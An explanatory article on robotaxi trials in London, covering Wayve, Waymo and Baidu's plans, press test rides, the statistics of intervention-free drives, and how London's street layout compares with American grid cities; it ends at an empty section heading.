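# London's streets as a test of robotaxi driving

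## What is a robotaxi, and which companies want to run them in London?

A robotaxi is a car for hire driven by software. Passengers book it through a phone app, as they would an Uber. In several cities in the United States and China, robotaxis already carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. No European city had such a service in October 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), a report by the elected members who scrutinise the capital's transport. London could be the first. The British company Wayve, the American company Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu all want to run robotaxis there and have put cars on its streets.

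The word "robotaxi" covers cars with a person on board as well as cars without one. On a supervised ride, the software drives while a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat, watches the road and can take the controls at any moment. Waymo calls this person a "specialist". Each takeover is called an intervention. A car runs driverless only when the driver's seat is empty. Publicity can obscure the difference. When Uber and Wayve held a party in Westminster in September 2026, the first invitations mentioned "autonomous rides in the city for the first time". The Londoner reported in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (2026) that the fleet being promoted had 12 cars, each with a driver in front, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers.

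The Society of Automotive Engineers' scale grades driving automation from zero to five, as Lewis (2026) explains in *Driverless cars in London*, a briefing for the London Assembly. At Level 0 the human does everything. Levels 1 and 2 cover aids that many new cars now have, such as cruise control that keeps pace with the traffic ahead. At Level 3 the car can handle some tasks alone in some conditions, but a human has to be ready to take over. At Level 4, the level that matters for robotaxis, no human needs to drive or take over as long as the car stays within a defined area and set of conditions. If something goes wrong, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop without relying on anyone inside. Level 5 removes the limits of place and weather, and one forecast that Lewis cites puts its arrival on the roads in 2035 or later.

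Because Level 4 covers driving only within set limits, a company whose car drives well on Phoenix's streets and in its weather still has to show that the car can do the same in London. The level describes what engineers designed the system to do, regardless of who is in the car, and companies routinely test software intended for Level 4 with a safety driver at the wheel.

A robotaxi drives by repeating a short cycle many times a second. Cameras pick up signs, signals and lane markings. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, and radar tracks how other vehicles are moving. The software uses this data to identify what is near the car, predict what each road user will do over the next few seconds, and plan a path that keeps clear of them. It then steers, brakes and accelerates to follow that path. For example, if a cyclist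 is coming up behind a parked van, the software predicts that the cyclist will swing out to pass, and the car slows to leave room. If the cyclist stops instead, the software changes the plan in the next cycle. Prediction, unlike sensing, depends on local habits, so a car that accurately detects the people on a London street may still mispredict what they will do.

Wayve trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to drive without a detailed stored map, whereas Waymo started its work in London by mapping the streets.

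### The companies and their cars

Wayve is a London company that supplies driving technology but does not make cars. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Self-driving taxis hit London* that Wayve presents itself as a provider of hardware and software that can go into any vehicle, and that in December 2025 it signed a deal with the carmaker Nissan for self-driving cars to go on sale in Japan and North America by 2027. Its London robotaxi is an electric Ford Mustang Mach-E fitted with Wayve's sensors and software, and passengers book it through Uber's app. Wayve and Uber plan to begin with supervised rides and remove the safety driver once the authorities allow it.

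Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has far more experience of running driverless cars than Wayve. It already operates without drivers in more than a dozen American cities, according to The Next Web's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). In London it will use the electric Jaguar I-PACE, which it also uses in the United States. Passengers will book through Waymo's own app, and a partner company, Moove, will handle the daily work of keeping the cars on the road. Waymo announced a more ambitious plan than Wayve's, to offer rides in 2026 "with no human behind the wheel".

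Baidu, best known in China for its search engine, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. It intends to bring its RT6, an electric car designed for robotaxi work, to London in partnership with Uber and its American rival Lyft, which also owns the European ride-hailing app Freenow. According to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026), Lyft will run the marketplace and the day-to-day operation, while Baidu will supply the cars and technical support. Lyft and Baidu hope to carry the public in 2027 and to run cars with no one at the wheel that year, but they have no launch date.

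Uber therefore has agreements with two of the three developers. A Londoner who opens Uber's app in a few years might get a car running Wayve's software or one running Baidu's, and the two could behave quite differently at the same junction.

### From the first trials to the first passengers

Until recently, self-driving cars in London meant small trials with safety drivers. The main dates are these:

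- In 2018 Wayve began training its software on the capital's roads.
- In April 2023 Wayve and the supermarket chain Asda announced a trial of self-driving grocery deliveries around Park Royal in west London. Lewis notes that an Asda employee and a Wayve safety driver both rode in the vehicles.
- On 10 June 2025 the government brought commercial pilots of self-driving vehicles forward to spring 2026, well before the full legal framework, which is due in the second half of 2027. Uber brought its own plans for a London trial forward to match.
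- On 15 October 2025 Waymo announced its London service. It expected to start testing within weeks, with a safety driver, according to TTNews' *Waymo Plans to Bring Its Driverless Taxis to London in 2026*.
- In December 2025 Uber and Lyft announced that they would try out Baidu's cars in Britain during 2026.
- In late January 2026 Waymo had about 24 cars in London, but people were still driving them while the company mapped the streets and collected data, as Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026) reported.
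- In February 2026 a Wayve car took an Associated Press reporter round a five-kilometre loop of North London.
- On 14 April 2026 Waymo (2026) announced that its software had started driving in London, with specialists behind the wheel. Its staff had by then driven tens of thousands of miles there by hand.
- On 15 May 2026 a permit scheme for self-driving passenger services came into force, and with it a legal route to driverless rides.
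- On 28 July 2026 Baidu and Freenow began road tests in Brent, a borough in north-west London. Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London* records that safety operators were in the cars.
- On 3 September 2026 Uber and Wayve opened their supervised service to the public. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the main roads and licenses taxis and private hire vehicles, had approved up to 15 cars for a year.

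Wayve had spent about eight years on London's roads before it carried a paying passenger there. Waymo's software had by then been driving in the city for less than five months, but Waymo had arrived with a great deal of driverless practice from elsewhere, so Wayve's longer time in London does not mean its software drives better.

### What became of the plans

Most of the announced dates slipped, including the spring 2026 start that ministers had promised for robotaxi services. The government did introduce its permit scheme that spring, as the transport minister Lord Hendy had told Parliament in February it would (Parallel Parliament, *Taxis*, 2026).

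Waymo missed its date too. In January 2026 its representatives told reporters that they planned to start a London passenger service by the end of September and be in full operation in the fourth quarter. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) gives a more detailed timetable, with a passenger pilot in April and a commercial service in September. In April the cars drove their first miles under software control, but with specialists on board and no public riders. None of the three official approvals that a driverless service needs had been granted by late August, and Popa reported that by mid-September no operator had permission to sell driverless rides in London. The Transport Committee's October report still described the companies as testing their cars and aiming to launch later in the year.

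The missed September date does not show whether Waymo's software was ready for London. The missing approvals are enough to explain the delay, since they would have prevented a launch however well the cars drove. Waymo was able to start new services elsewhere, and opened to the public in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas over the same few weeks.

Wayve's service with Uber opened in September, months after the spring start that Uber had planned, and with a person at the wheel. The cars' licence requires one however well the software performs. At the launch, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, Sarfraz Maredia, said that the process of getting approval to remove the safety driver was "still playing out", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), and it was unclear how long that would take. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London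 Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported on 1 November that licensed drivers were still in the cars. Baidu had shown an RT6 at a demonstration in London ten days earlier and was keeping to its target of 2027. Waymo had two months left to meet the date it hoped for, full operation by the end of 2026.

### The Knowledge and the cab trade's doubts

London's black-cab drivers are not convinced that robotaxis suit their city. A black cab is a taxi that passengers can hail in the street, whereas a private hire vehicle, such as an Uber, has to be booked. To qualify, black-cab drivers spend years memorising hundreds of routes through the capital for an exam called the Knowledge. They are proud of it, and the trade has previously opposed newcomers who haven't passed it, most visibly when Uber arrived.

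Steven McNamara, general secretary of the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, told Chan that self-driving taxis were "a solution looking for a problem". He doubted that they would have any advantage on London's convoluted road network, whose pattern goes back to Roman times, unlike the grids of San Francisco and Phoenix where Waymo became known. McNamara represents drivers who would compete with robotaxis, which may bias his view, but they also drive in London all day.

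The Knowledge is weaker evidence on this point than it may seem, because it tests finding the way, which is the part of the job that computers took over first. An Uber driver follows a route on a screen, and a robotaxi can calculate one just as easily. An exam that takes a person years to pass may therefore be easy for a machine. The tangle of streets that makes the exam so long is still relevant, because a car has to get through each narrow road and awkward junction as well as know that it is there.

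Some of the taxi trade's objections to robotaxis have nothing to do with driving. Frank O'Beirne, who has driven a black cab for 14 years, described taking two blind passengers to a restaurant near Leicester Square. He parked at a cab rank and walked them across the street, where the restaurant turned out to be in the basement of a casino. Better driving would not enable a robotaxi to do that. Kevin Vincent, who directs a research centre on self-driving vehicles at Coventry University, also expected demand for human drivers to last, particularly among visitors who want someone to ask about the area. He thought robotaxis would be most useful well away from central London, in villages that have lost their buses.

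McNamara's other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is about driving. Pedestrians in Britain can legally cross the road almost anywhere, and in his experience it is nearly impossible to drive in London without someone walking out in front of the car. He asked how robotaxis would deal with so many people in a city of nearly ten million.

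## What did Wayve's five-kilometre drive in February 2026 show?

Wayve took the Associated Press on a three-mile (five-kilometre) loop of North London, among pedestrians, in one of its Mustang Mach-Es, with the software steering. Chan described the ride in a story published on 23 February 2026, in which McNamara also raised his doubts about pedestrians. The ride probably took place around 9 February, because a photograph caption in Newsday (2026), which ran the same story, gives that date for an interview with Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall.

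Traffic was heavy on part of the route. The car avoided cyclists and jaywalkers and got past roadworks. On a straight, open stretch it held a steady 19 mph (30 km/h), just under the speed limit. Chan noted only one moment that wasn't smooth, when a traffic light changed as the car approached and it braked firmly enough to jolt the passengers lightly forward.

That jolt may not have been a fault. At 19 mph (about 8.5 metres a second), a car that is 30 metres from the line when the light changes can stop with gentle braking. At 15 metres it has to brake twice as hard, at about a quarter of the force of gravity, which passengers would feel with a human driver too. Either the software responded late or the light changed when the car was already close to the line, and it is impossible to tell which without the car's speed and distance.

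Chan wrote that the car got round "without any problems". This suggests that nobody touched the controls, since a takeover would have been a problem worth reporting, but Chan does not say so. Chan also does not say who sat in the driver's seat. The ride was almost certainly supervised, because Wayve was testing its Fords with backup drivers at the wheel at the time and the law required a human who could take control.

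More importantly, Chan does not mention who chose the loop, whether Wayve's cars had practised it, or how many other runs that week had needed an intervention. A company giving a demonstration has good reason to pick roads that its car handles well. If Wayve's staff knew of a nearby junction that gave the software trouble, they could have avoided it without a passenger knowing. There is no evidence that they did, but Wayve works from a site on York Way, near King's Cross, and its software has probably had most practice on the streets of North London.

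### Other rides in Wayve's cars

Wayve had given at least one journalist a much longer ride the previous autumn. Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future* (November 2025) reported that the safety driver did not touch the wheel or pedals during a trip of nearly an hour. After about 40 minutes, the car came to an unprotected right turn, where no signal stops the other traffic, into a busy street. Because Britain drives on the left, a car turning right out of a side road must cross the traffic coming from its right and join the traffic coming from its left. A parked black cab obstructed the view to the left. The Ford crept out until there was a gap, then joined the traffic.

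A competent human driver creeps forward at such a turn because every half-metre reveals more of the road while the car's nose is still barely in it. A car that waited for a perfect view might have been stuck until the cab moved. The manoeuvre is better evidence of skill than driving at a steady 19 mph on an open street, because it requires judging how far to edge out and which gap is long enough.

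Hart, a reporter for the technology site The Verge, had a less comfortable trip at about the same time. In *I rode in one of the UK’s first self-driving cars*, he compared the car's driving to his sister's just after she got her licence. The car slowed when food couriers on electric bikes cut in front. It coped with roadworks, buses, learner drivers and a person on crutches who veered into the street, though more cautiously than a Londoner probably would have. Near Pentonville Prison it drove slowly behind a cyclist whom Hart felt sure even he could have overtaken safely, though he had not driven since passing his test 15 years earlier. Hart kept glancing at the safety driver's hands, half expecting a takeover, but the car returned to Wayve's base without one.

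The most alarming moment of Hart's ride came when a blind man with a cane edged out between two parked cars. The car had slowed and changed course before Hart could react. The scene seemed so convenient that he asked Wayve whether it had been staged, and the company said it had not. If that is true, the encounter is valuable evidence, because whoever planned the route could not have foreseen it.

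In about June 2026, BBC London's transport correspondent rode in a bolder car, as described in the BBC's *London's driverless revolution*. When a bus pulled in while cyclists and vans were approaching from the other direction, the car overtook it without hesitating and left room for a bike. It stopped to let one pedestrian over a zebra crossing, but accelerated across another zebra while people dithered beside it. The correspondent admired this decisiveness. Others might not, because under the Highway Code, drivers should give way to people waiting to cross, and the software had to judge whether these people were waiting or just standing there. The correspondent mentioned no takeover, but good drivers could still disagree about a decision the car made without one.

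Wayve's car may have driven more confidently in June than in the previous autumn because its software had improved, or just because the streets were different. Two passengers' rides on two routes are not enough to tell which.

Members of the London Assembly's transport committee took a 15-minute ride in Islington on 15 June 2026. The committee's chair, Caroline Russell, called it smooth and "really quite dull". She praised the car for keeping to speed limits, giving cyclists enough room and watching for pedestrians, according to PHTM's *London politicians trial driverless taxis in Islington* (2026), a report in a trade paper for taxi and private hire drivers. Wright, in *How will ‘robotaxis’ work in London?*, wrote that the trip left her "reassured". She was more guarded with her local paper. Loubser, in *So, would you let a Robocab take you home?*, reports that she felt neither safer nor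 less safe than with a human driver. Russell added that they had been going "very very slowly", and that on a test drive with a camera "everyone is going to be doing everything as properly as possible", which is a fair criticism of every ride described so far.

Reporters rode in the cars again when the public service opened in September 2026. During the New York Times ride, described in The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026), the safety driver sat with hands in lap. A CBS News reporter also tried one of the cars that week.

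### Takeovers and cars that got stuck

When Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates rode through central London in a Wayve car in 2023, the safety driver took control several times, according to his account, reported by NBC New York. The safety driver did not take control during Autocar's hour-long ride in 2025. This suggests real progress over two years, although the routes differed and Gates described his as one of the hardest driving environments imaginable.

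The more recent reports of problems come from people outside the cars. A cab driver told the New York Times about two self-driving cars that met facing each other and stayed stuck until their safety drivers took over. Christian Wolmar, a transport writer and long-standing sceptic about driverless cars, recalled in *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026) that he overtook a test car that had stopped in the middle of a single-lane, one-way road, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked ahead was in its way. Karen Teale, a black-cab driver, told the BBC that she and her colleagues laugh at the cars for "going down the tunnels the wrong way", but she gave no date or place.

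None of these witnesses named the operator, so the cars may have been Wayve's or a rival's. In Teale's case a human may have been driving, since companies also drive their cars by hand to collect data. The stories are also biased in the opposite direction from the press rides. Companies invite guests when they expect a ride to go well, while bystanders notice a car that blocks the road and ignore one that drives past normally. The true performance probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two.

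### The arithmetic of a clean run

There is a standard way to work out how much a run without failures can prove. Suppose that interventions happen at random, at an average rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is then e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

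e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians round −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, to 3 and call this the rule of three. For the five-kilometre Associated Press loop, dividing 3 by 5 gives a limit of 0.6 interventions per kilometre, or one every 1.7 km. A car that averaged three interventions per loop would still complete one loop in twenty without any.

This limit is not an estimate of how well Wayve's car drives. The true rate could be thousands of times lower. The difficulty is that cars of very different quality would usually produce the same newspaper story:

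| Average distance between interventions | Chance of a clean five-kilometre loop |
|---|---|
| 1.7 km | 5% |
| 5 km | 37% |
| 10 km | 61% |
| 50 km | 90% |
| 1,000 km | 99.5% |
| 10,000 km | 99.95% |

A car that needed help every 50 km would need it on about one trip in ten if its trips averaged five kilometres. That would make it useless as a driverless taxi, but nine out of ten journalists who rode in it round this loop would report a faultless drive.

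The same reasoning applies to Hart's encounter with the blind man. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the same 95% level, with a car that succeeds only one time in twenty. Wayve's car may well be better than that, but showing it would take evidence beyond that one encounter.

Adding the rides together helps a little. Most of the accounts give no distance, but if all the rides by press and politicians since autumn 2025 totalled 60 km with no takeover, the upper limit on the intervention rate would be one every 20 km. That is still far too often for a car with no one in the driver's seat.

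### Distances for rarer failures

Showing that a car fails less than once in 10,000 km takes about 30,000 km of driving without a failure, or 6,000 laps of the Associated Press loop. If the car fails once along the way, the requirement rises to about 47,000 km. The 15 cars in the September service would together cover 30,000 km in ten days if each drove 200 km a day.

Deaths are so rare that the same method is almost useless for a fleet of that size. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016), the study that largely started the debate about "miles needed". They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The distance is three divided by the rate, or about 275 million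 miles (440 million km). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. Fifteen cars covering 200 km a day each would need about 400 years. Halving the target rate doubles the distance, and British roads have fewer deaths per mile than American ones, so showing that self-driving cars match British drivers would take even longer.

Driving 275 million miles would show only that the cars were no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take billions of miles to show that they were 20% safer, because similar rates are hard to tell apart. Less serious harms are easier to measure. At the rate they used for reported injuries, 77 per 100 million miles, the distance the cars must drive without one falls to 3.9 million miles, which the 15 imaginary London cars could cover in a little under six years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that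 developers could not prove safety by test driving alone and would also need other methods.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that each kilometre is an independent trial, but real failures cluster. If the software cannot handle one junction, it may fail there on most visits and almost nowhere else, so 6,000 laps of one loop would show how well it drives that loop but very little about how it drives the next street. Driving the same distance over thousands of different roads is a much better test.

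It also assumes that the software stays the same. The differences between Gates's ride and Autocar's show that Wayve's has changed. Strictly, the count of kilometres should restart with every new version. Engineers would reasonably object that this throws away useful evidence, since an update seldom changes everything. But carrying the old kilometres forward assumes that no update makes the driving worse, which also needs checking.

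The test roads must also resemble those on which the car will work. Russell pointed out to Loubser that the experience might be different at 70 mph on a motorway, and none of the accounts describes driving near that speed. The September service is a better sample than a press loop because passengers choose where to go, and CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) reported that the cars could travel anywhere in London except to the airport. The sample is still filtered, though, because passengers cannot ask for a robotaxi, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. Uber's app matches them with one, and they may decline. Annie Duvnjak of Uber told the BBC that self-driving cars would be unable to take certain routes. If the app keeps the cars off hard routes, the intervention rate will be lower than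 it would be across London as a whole.

Interventions are also an imperfect measure of how well the software drives. A nervous safety driver may take over when the software was about to brake anyway, while one who wants to impress a guest may wait a second longer than usual. Some poor driving never leads to a takeover. Hart's car could have followed that cyclist for a mile, with a queue building up behind it, and no intervention would have been recorded.

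### What a short ride can still show

A passenger can judge a car's smoothness, speed and willingness to overtake within minutes, because these depend on small decisions it makes constantly. Hart's impression of timidity therefore rests on far more data than anything he could conclude from his single meeting with the blind man. A short drive can also show that the software is capable of a particular manoeuvre. Autocar's right turn shows that Wayve's car can pull out past an obstructed view, but not how often it would get it wrong.

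A short ride is also much better at showing that a system is bad than that it is good. The BBC's correspondent had ridden in a different self-driving car on the A3 about ten years earlier. It failed to recognise a road sweeper and accelerated, and the safety driver had to step in. Had the same thing happened to the Associated Press in February 2026, it would have been strong evidence against Wayve, because a car that fails once in 10,000 km has only a 0.05% chance of failing in any given five. The clean loop is weak evidence in Wayve's favour. The software was unlikely to still be failing every kilometre or so in ordinary North London traffic, but the drive rules out little else.

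### The missing intervention rate

A published intervention rate would be more informative than any number of press rides, but Wayve, Waymo and Baidu do not appear to have released one for London. For years, California required companies testing there to report annually how many miles they drove and how many times a human took over. The figures were flawed because companies differed over which takeovers to count and tested on roads of varying difficulty, but outsiders could still see whether a company's own numbers were improving.

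The data for a London figure should exist, because a fleet that carries passengers every day with a safety driver aboard is well placed to record each takeover. Researchers see this as one reason for having the supervised stage. In the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, Khastgir welcomed the licensing of Wayve's cars and said that its immediate value "lies in the safety evidence it can generate".

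To be useful to anyone outside the company, the takeover figure would need to come with the reason for each takeover, the kind of road, the software version, and an estimate of what would have happened if the safety driver had done nothing. Without those details, one takeover per 500 km could mean a car that stops and waits for help, or one that drives at a pedestrian until somebody brakes. Engineers can estimate what would have happened by replaying the recorded scene in simulation with the software left in control.

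## How does London's road layout differ from an American grid?

Any takeover figure depends partly on the kind of road, and London's roads have a reputation for being difficult. Fortune (2026) suggested that the city's "ancient road layout" could pose special challenges for robotaxis, and a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times called the layout medieval and a maze. McNamara, of the cab drivers' association, made the usual contrast with the grids of San Francisco and Phoenix, where straight streets are supposed to cross at right angles.

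Only a small part of London is ancient. The City of London, the district that the Romans walled and medieval Londoners rebuilt, covers just over one of the capital's roughly 600 square miles. Builders laid out most of the rest in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, often around the lanes of villages that London had absorbed. Some of the Roman routes are among the simplest to drive. Edgware Road, which follows one of them, runs almost straight for miles.

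### Measuring a grid

Street measurements can settle whether American robotaxi cities are grids. In *Urban Spatial Order*, Geoff Boeing (2018) measured the street networks of 100 cities using OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers maintain. Boeing took the compass bearing of each stretch of street between junctions. A stretch that runs east at 90° also runs west at 270°, so each one counts twice, once in each direction.

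Boeing sorted these bearings into 36 bins of 10° each, then calculated the entropy, a measure of how evenly the bearings spread across the bins. If p is the share of bearings in a bin, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where Σ means adding up over all the bins and ln is the natural logarithm. In a perfect grid, four bins hold a quarter of the bearings each, so H = ln 4 = 1.386. If streets ran equally in every direction, each bin would hold one thirty-sixth, and H would be ln 36 = 3.584. Real cities fall in between. Boeing converted the entropy into an index of grid order, written φ, that is 1 for a single perfect grid and 0 for complete disorder:

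φ = 1 − ((H − ln 4) / (ln 36 − ln 4))²

For Phoenix, H is 2.801. The fraction in the brackets is 0.644, its square is 0.415, and φ is therefore about 0.59. Boeing squared the fraction so that φ could be read as the extent to which a city follows one grid.

The table gives Boeing's figures for London and five American cities. Street length is the median distance between junctions. Four-way junctions and dead ends are percentages of all the points where streets meet or stop. The last column shows how much longer the streets are than straight lines between the same points.

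| City | Grid order (φ) | Entropy (H) | Street length | Four-way junctions | Dead ends | Extra length from bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.015 | 3.566 | 70 m | 7.0% | 25.1% | 6.1% |
| Boston | 0.026 | 3.554 | 77 m | 21.1% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| San Francisco | 0.278 | 3.253 | 94 m | 45.4% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Atlanta | 0.315 | 3.204 | 113 m | 15.3% | 16.4% | 7.4% |
| Los Angeles | 0.348 | 3.161 | 110 m | 27.3% | 17.1% | 4.8% |
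| Phoenix | 0.586 | 2.801 | 97 m | 17.1% | 18.6% | 7.3% |

If H is the entropy of a city's street directions, e raised to the power H is the number of equally full direction bins that would give the same entropy. Out of a possible 36, this number is about 35 for London, 26 for San Francisco and 16 for Phoenix. For a perfect grid it would be four.

### Where the contrast holds

London's streets are about as disordered as streets can be, while American cities are on average much closer to grids. The American and Canadian cities in Boeing's sample average 0.427 on the index, compared with 0.033 for the European ones, and the 16 most ordered of the 100 cities are all in the US or Canada. Phoenix fits the popular picture of an American grid well, as do Denver, at 0.678, and Las Vegas, at 0.542, where Waymo opened to the public in 2026.

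San Francisco fits the American grid less well. Its index of 0.278 puts it nearer to complete disorder than to a single grid. Part of the reason is that the streets south of Market Street lie at an angle to those north of it, but two perfect grids of equal size, set at an angle, would fill eight bins and still score 0.90. San Francisco must also have many streets that follow neither grid, including those that bend round its hills. It still feels like a grid to a driver, though. If dead ends are left out, about half of its junctions are crossroads, and its streets are the straightest of the six cities.

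Atlanta is a better counterexample. It scores slightly higher than San Francisco for order, but only 18% of its junctions, excluding dead ends, are crossroads, and its streets bend more than London's. Waymo was carrying passengers there by September 2025, when Lewis listed it as one of the company's five cities, along with Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars have so far had plenty of practice outside regular grids, although a robotaxi's service area seldom matches the city limits that Boeing used.

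Even Phoenix is less of a grid than its reputation suggests. Almost a fifth of the points in its network are dead ends, and its streets bend more than London's. Its main roads form a large, regular grid, but many of the side streets between them loop through housing estates. When Boeing gave longer stretches of road more weight, London's entropy hardly changed, but Phoenix's fell from 2.801 to 2.563, which is consistent with its long roads being the orderly ones.

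Some American cities also have streets that run in disordered directions. Charlotte, North Carolina, was the most disordered of the 100 cities, with an index of 0.002. Boston comes close to London because its small grids don't line up with one another and the city absorbed towns that already had their own streets. Paris is as disordered as London, at 0.016, but 24% of the points in its network are four-way junctions and only 5% are dead ends. London is unusual mainly for its many side roads that end at another street or go nowhere.

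### What the index leaves out

A street's bearing matters most for navigation. *Entropy and the City* (2024), a review of this field, reports that people from cities with disordered streets, such as Rio de Janeiro, navigated better in less ordered digital environments. It also notes that the same street plan can hold very different arrangements of buildings. Computers navigate easily, so a city could score close to zero and still be easy for a robotaxi if its roads were wide and its junctions clear.

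The index also does not measure how wide a street is, whether cars park on it, or how far a driver can see. Most of the features that make London difficult for a driver are local ones like these. The index does not show whether anybody planned the street, either. A developer planned Seven Dials, near Covent Garden, in the 1690s, although its seven streets, which meet around a pillar with sundials on it, look unplanned.

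### Junctions and roundabouts

About two-thirds of the points in London's street network are three-way junctions, most of them places where a side road joins a larger one. An ordinary three-way junction is simpler than a crossroads, with nine points where vehicles' paths can cross, join or split, compared with 32. But the junctions come quickly, since a car at 20 mph covers the median London street between them in about eight seconds. At 25 mph, a common limit in American cities, a car would take a little over eight seconds to cover San Francisco's longer median street, so London's lower speeds offset most of the difference in length.

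Most of these side-road junctions have no signals, so the car has to decide when to go. According to TfL's March 2026 road safety plan, *Vision Zero action plan 2*, nearly half of the deaths and serious injuries on London's roads happen at side roads and other junctions without traffic lights, mainly because of turning vehicles. A robotaxi will therefore meet the city's most common setting for serious crashes many times on every trip. Each of these junctions is not necessarily more dangerous than one with lights, because London has far more of them.

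Some junctions are awkward because of their shape. Where two roads meet at a sharp angle, a human driver has to look back over a shoulder to see what is coming. A robotaxi with sensors all round has less trouble, unless a parked van blocks its view from where it is waiting. Junctions with five or more arms are harder for software. The car has to work out which traffic light applies to its lane and predict which of several exits each other vehicle will take. A vehicle indicating left could be heading for either of two roads.

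Roundabouts were the first difficulty Wayve's Alex Kendall mentioned in CBS News's report on the London launch. Traffic on a British roundabout goes clockwise, and drivers joining it give way to vehicles from the right. Drivers should signal left after passing the exit before the one they want, to show waiting traffic that they are about to leave. Many signal late or not at all, so the software has to predict from a car's speed and path whether it will leave or continue.

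A car on the roundabout that is 15 metres to the robotaxi's right and moving at 15 mph will reach the robotaxi's entry in just over two seconds. If the car is going to exit before then, the robotaxi can go now, but if the car stays on, going now would put the robotaxi in its path. If the robotaxi waits to see whether the car exits, another may already have taken its place, and at busy times this can go on for minutes. Human drivers usually solve this by rolling forward slowly, ready to stop, so that they need only a small gap.

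At a mini-roundabout, drivers follow the same rule of giving way to the right, but in a much smaller space. The centre is a white circle, painted on the road or slightly raised, and drivers must go round it unless their vehicle is too big to do so. Cars reach it within a second or two of each other, so drivers have less time to judge what others intend to do. If four cars arrive together, one from each arm, every driver has somebody on the right to give way to. The rule doesn't settle who goes first, so someone has to nod, wave or edge out. A similar problem arises at American all-way stops, where every driver must stop and the first to arrive goes first. Waymo's cars have had a lot of practice at all-way stops, but Britain does not use them.

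Boeing's data cannot show how much of London's difference from San Francisco comes from roundabouts. OpenStreetMap draws a full-size roundabout as a ring, so one with four arms becomes several three-way junctions. This makes side-road junctions seem slightly more common in London than they are.

### Sight lines and the 20 mph limit

A driver can safely go only as fast as the view ahead allows. TfL gives the stopping distance as 12 metres at 20 mph, 23 metres at 30 mph and 36 metres at 40 mph. If a bend or a parked lorry cuts the clear view to 15 metres, a car can stop in time at 20 mph but not at 30 mph. At 20 mph, a car travels half of the 12 metres while a human driver reacts. Software that reacted in a third of the time would save about four metres, but the car would still need six metres to brake.

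Cars now block more of the view. TfL warns that large SUVs block the sight lines people need at junctions, and that half of new cars are too wide for the minimum specified parking space. Waymo's roof sensors help its cars see over a parked hatchback, but no camera or lidar can see through a tall van.

London's low speed limits offset some of this. As of 2025, 52% of London's roads had a 20 mph limit. In 21 of its 33 local authorities, the limit covered more than three-quarters of the roads. The local authorities run about 95% of the network, and TfL runs the rest. TfL has introduced 20 mph limits on 267 km of its roads since 2018.

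TfL's *Lowering Speed Limits Programme*, updated on 12 November 2026, lists seven places where the next speed limit reductions will start in early 2027, some from 30 to 20 mph and others from 40 to 30 mph. TfL has promised to lower the limit on at least 65 km more of its roads by 2030, which would put over 80% of its network in central and inner London at 20 mph. By 2035 it wants 20 mph to be the default on its roads there.

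London's slower traffic gives a robotaxi an advantage over many American cities. If a car needs a six-second gap to turn across traffic moving at 20 mph, it has to see about 54 metres up the road to know that the gap is there. On an American main road where traffic moves at 45 mph, it has to see 120 metres and correctly judge the speed of a car that far away. Phoenix's wide, straight streets provide this longer view, but a car there also needs it because the traffic is faster.

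Nearly half of London's roads still have a higher limit, however. The limit will probably change several times on a long trip, so a robotaxi has to detect every sign. Roads with limits of 40 or 50 mph make up only 5% of the network by length but have about 17% of its fatal collisions.

A car that never breaks the speed limit can also slow the traffic behind it. When TfL fitted buses with technology that helps prevent speeding, it found that the average speed of vehicles close behind them in a 20 mph zone fell from 17.9 to 16.8 mph. Robotaxis could have a similar effect on roads too narrow for overtaking. This would annoy some drivers, and the software would also have to predict what an annoyed driver close behind might do.

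### Driving on the left

London traffic drives on the left, which reverses the geometry of American roads without making driving harder. The difficult turn across oncoming traffic is the right turn in London and the left turn in Los Angeles, and London's roundabouts run clockwise instead of anticlockwise. A programmer can reverse a written rule such as "keep right" in minutes. Changing what a neural network has learned from millions of examples takes more work, because that includes where hazards tend to appear as well as which side to drive on.

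Flipping American video horizontally would produce some of the missing examples, but it would also reverse the writing on signs, and British rules differ from American ones in more than the side of the road. In much of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping, but London drivers may not make the equivalent left turn. British traffic lights also show red and amber together before green, which American lights do not.

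American drivers generally have to park facing the same way as the traffic beside them, but in Britain they can park facing either way during the day. A row of parked cars facing the robotaxi on its own side of the road may therefore be normal. Software that had learned to treat this as a sign of a one-way street or an oncoming car would often be wrong on London's terraced streets.

### Two cars on a one-lane street

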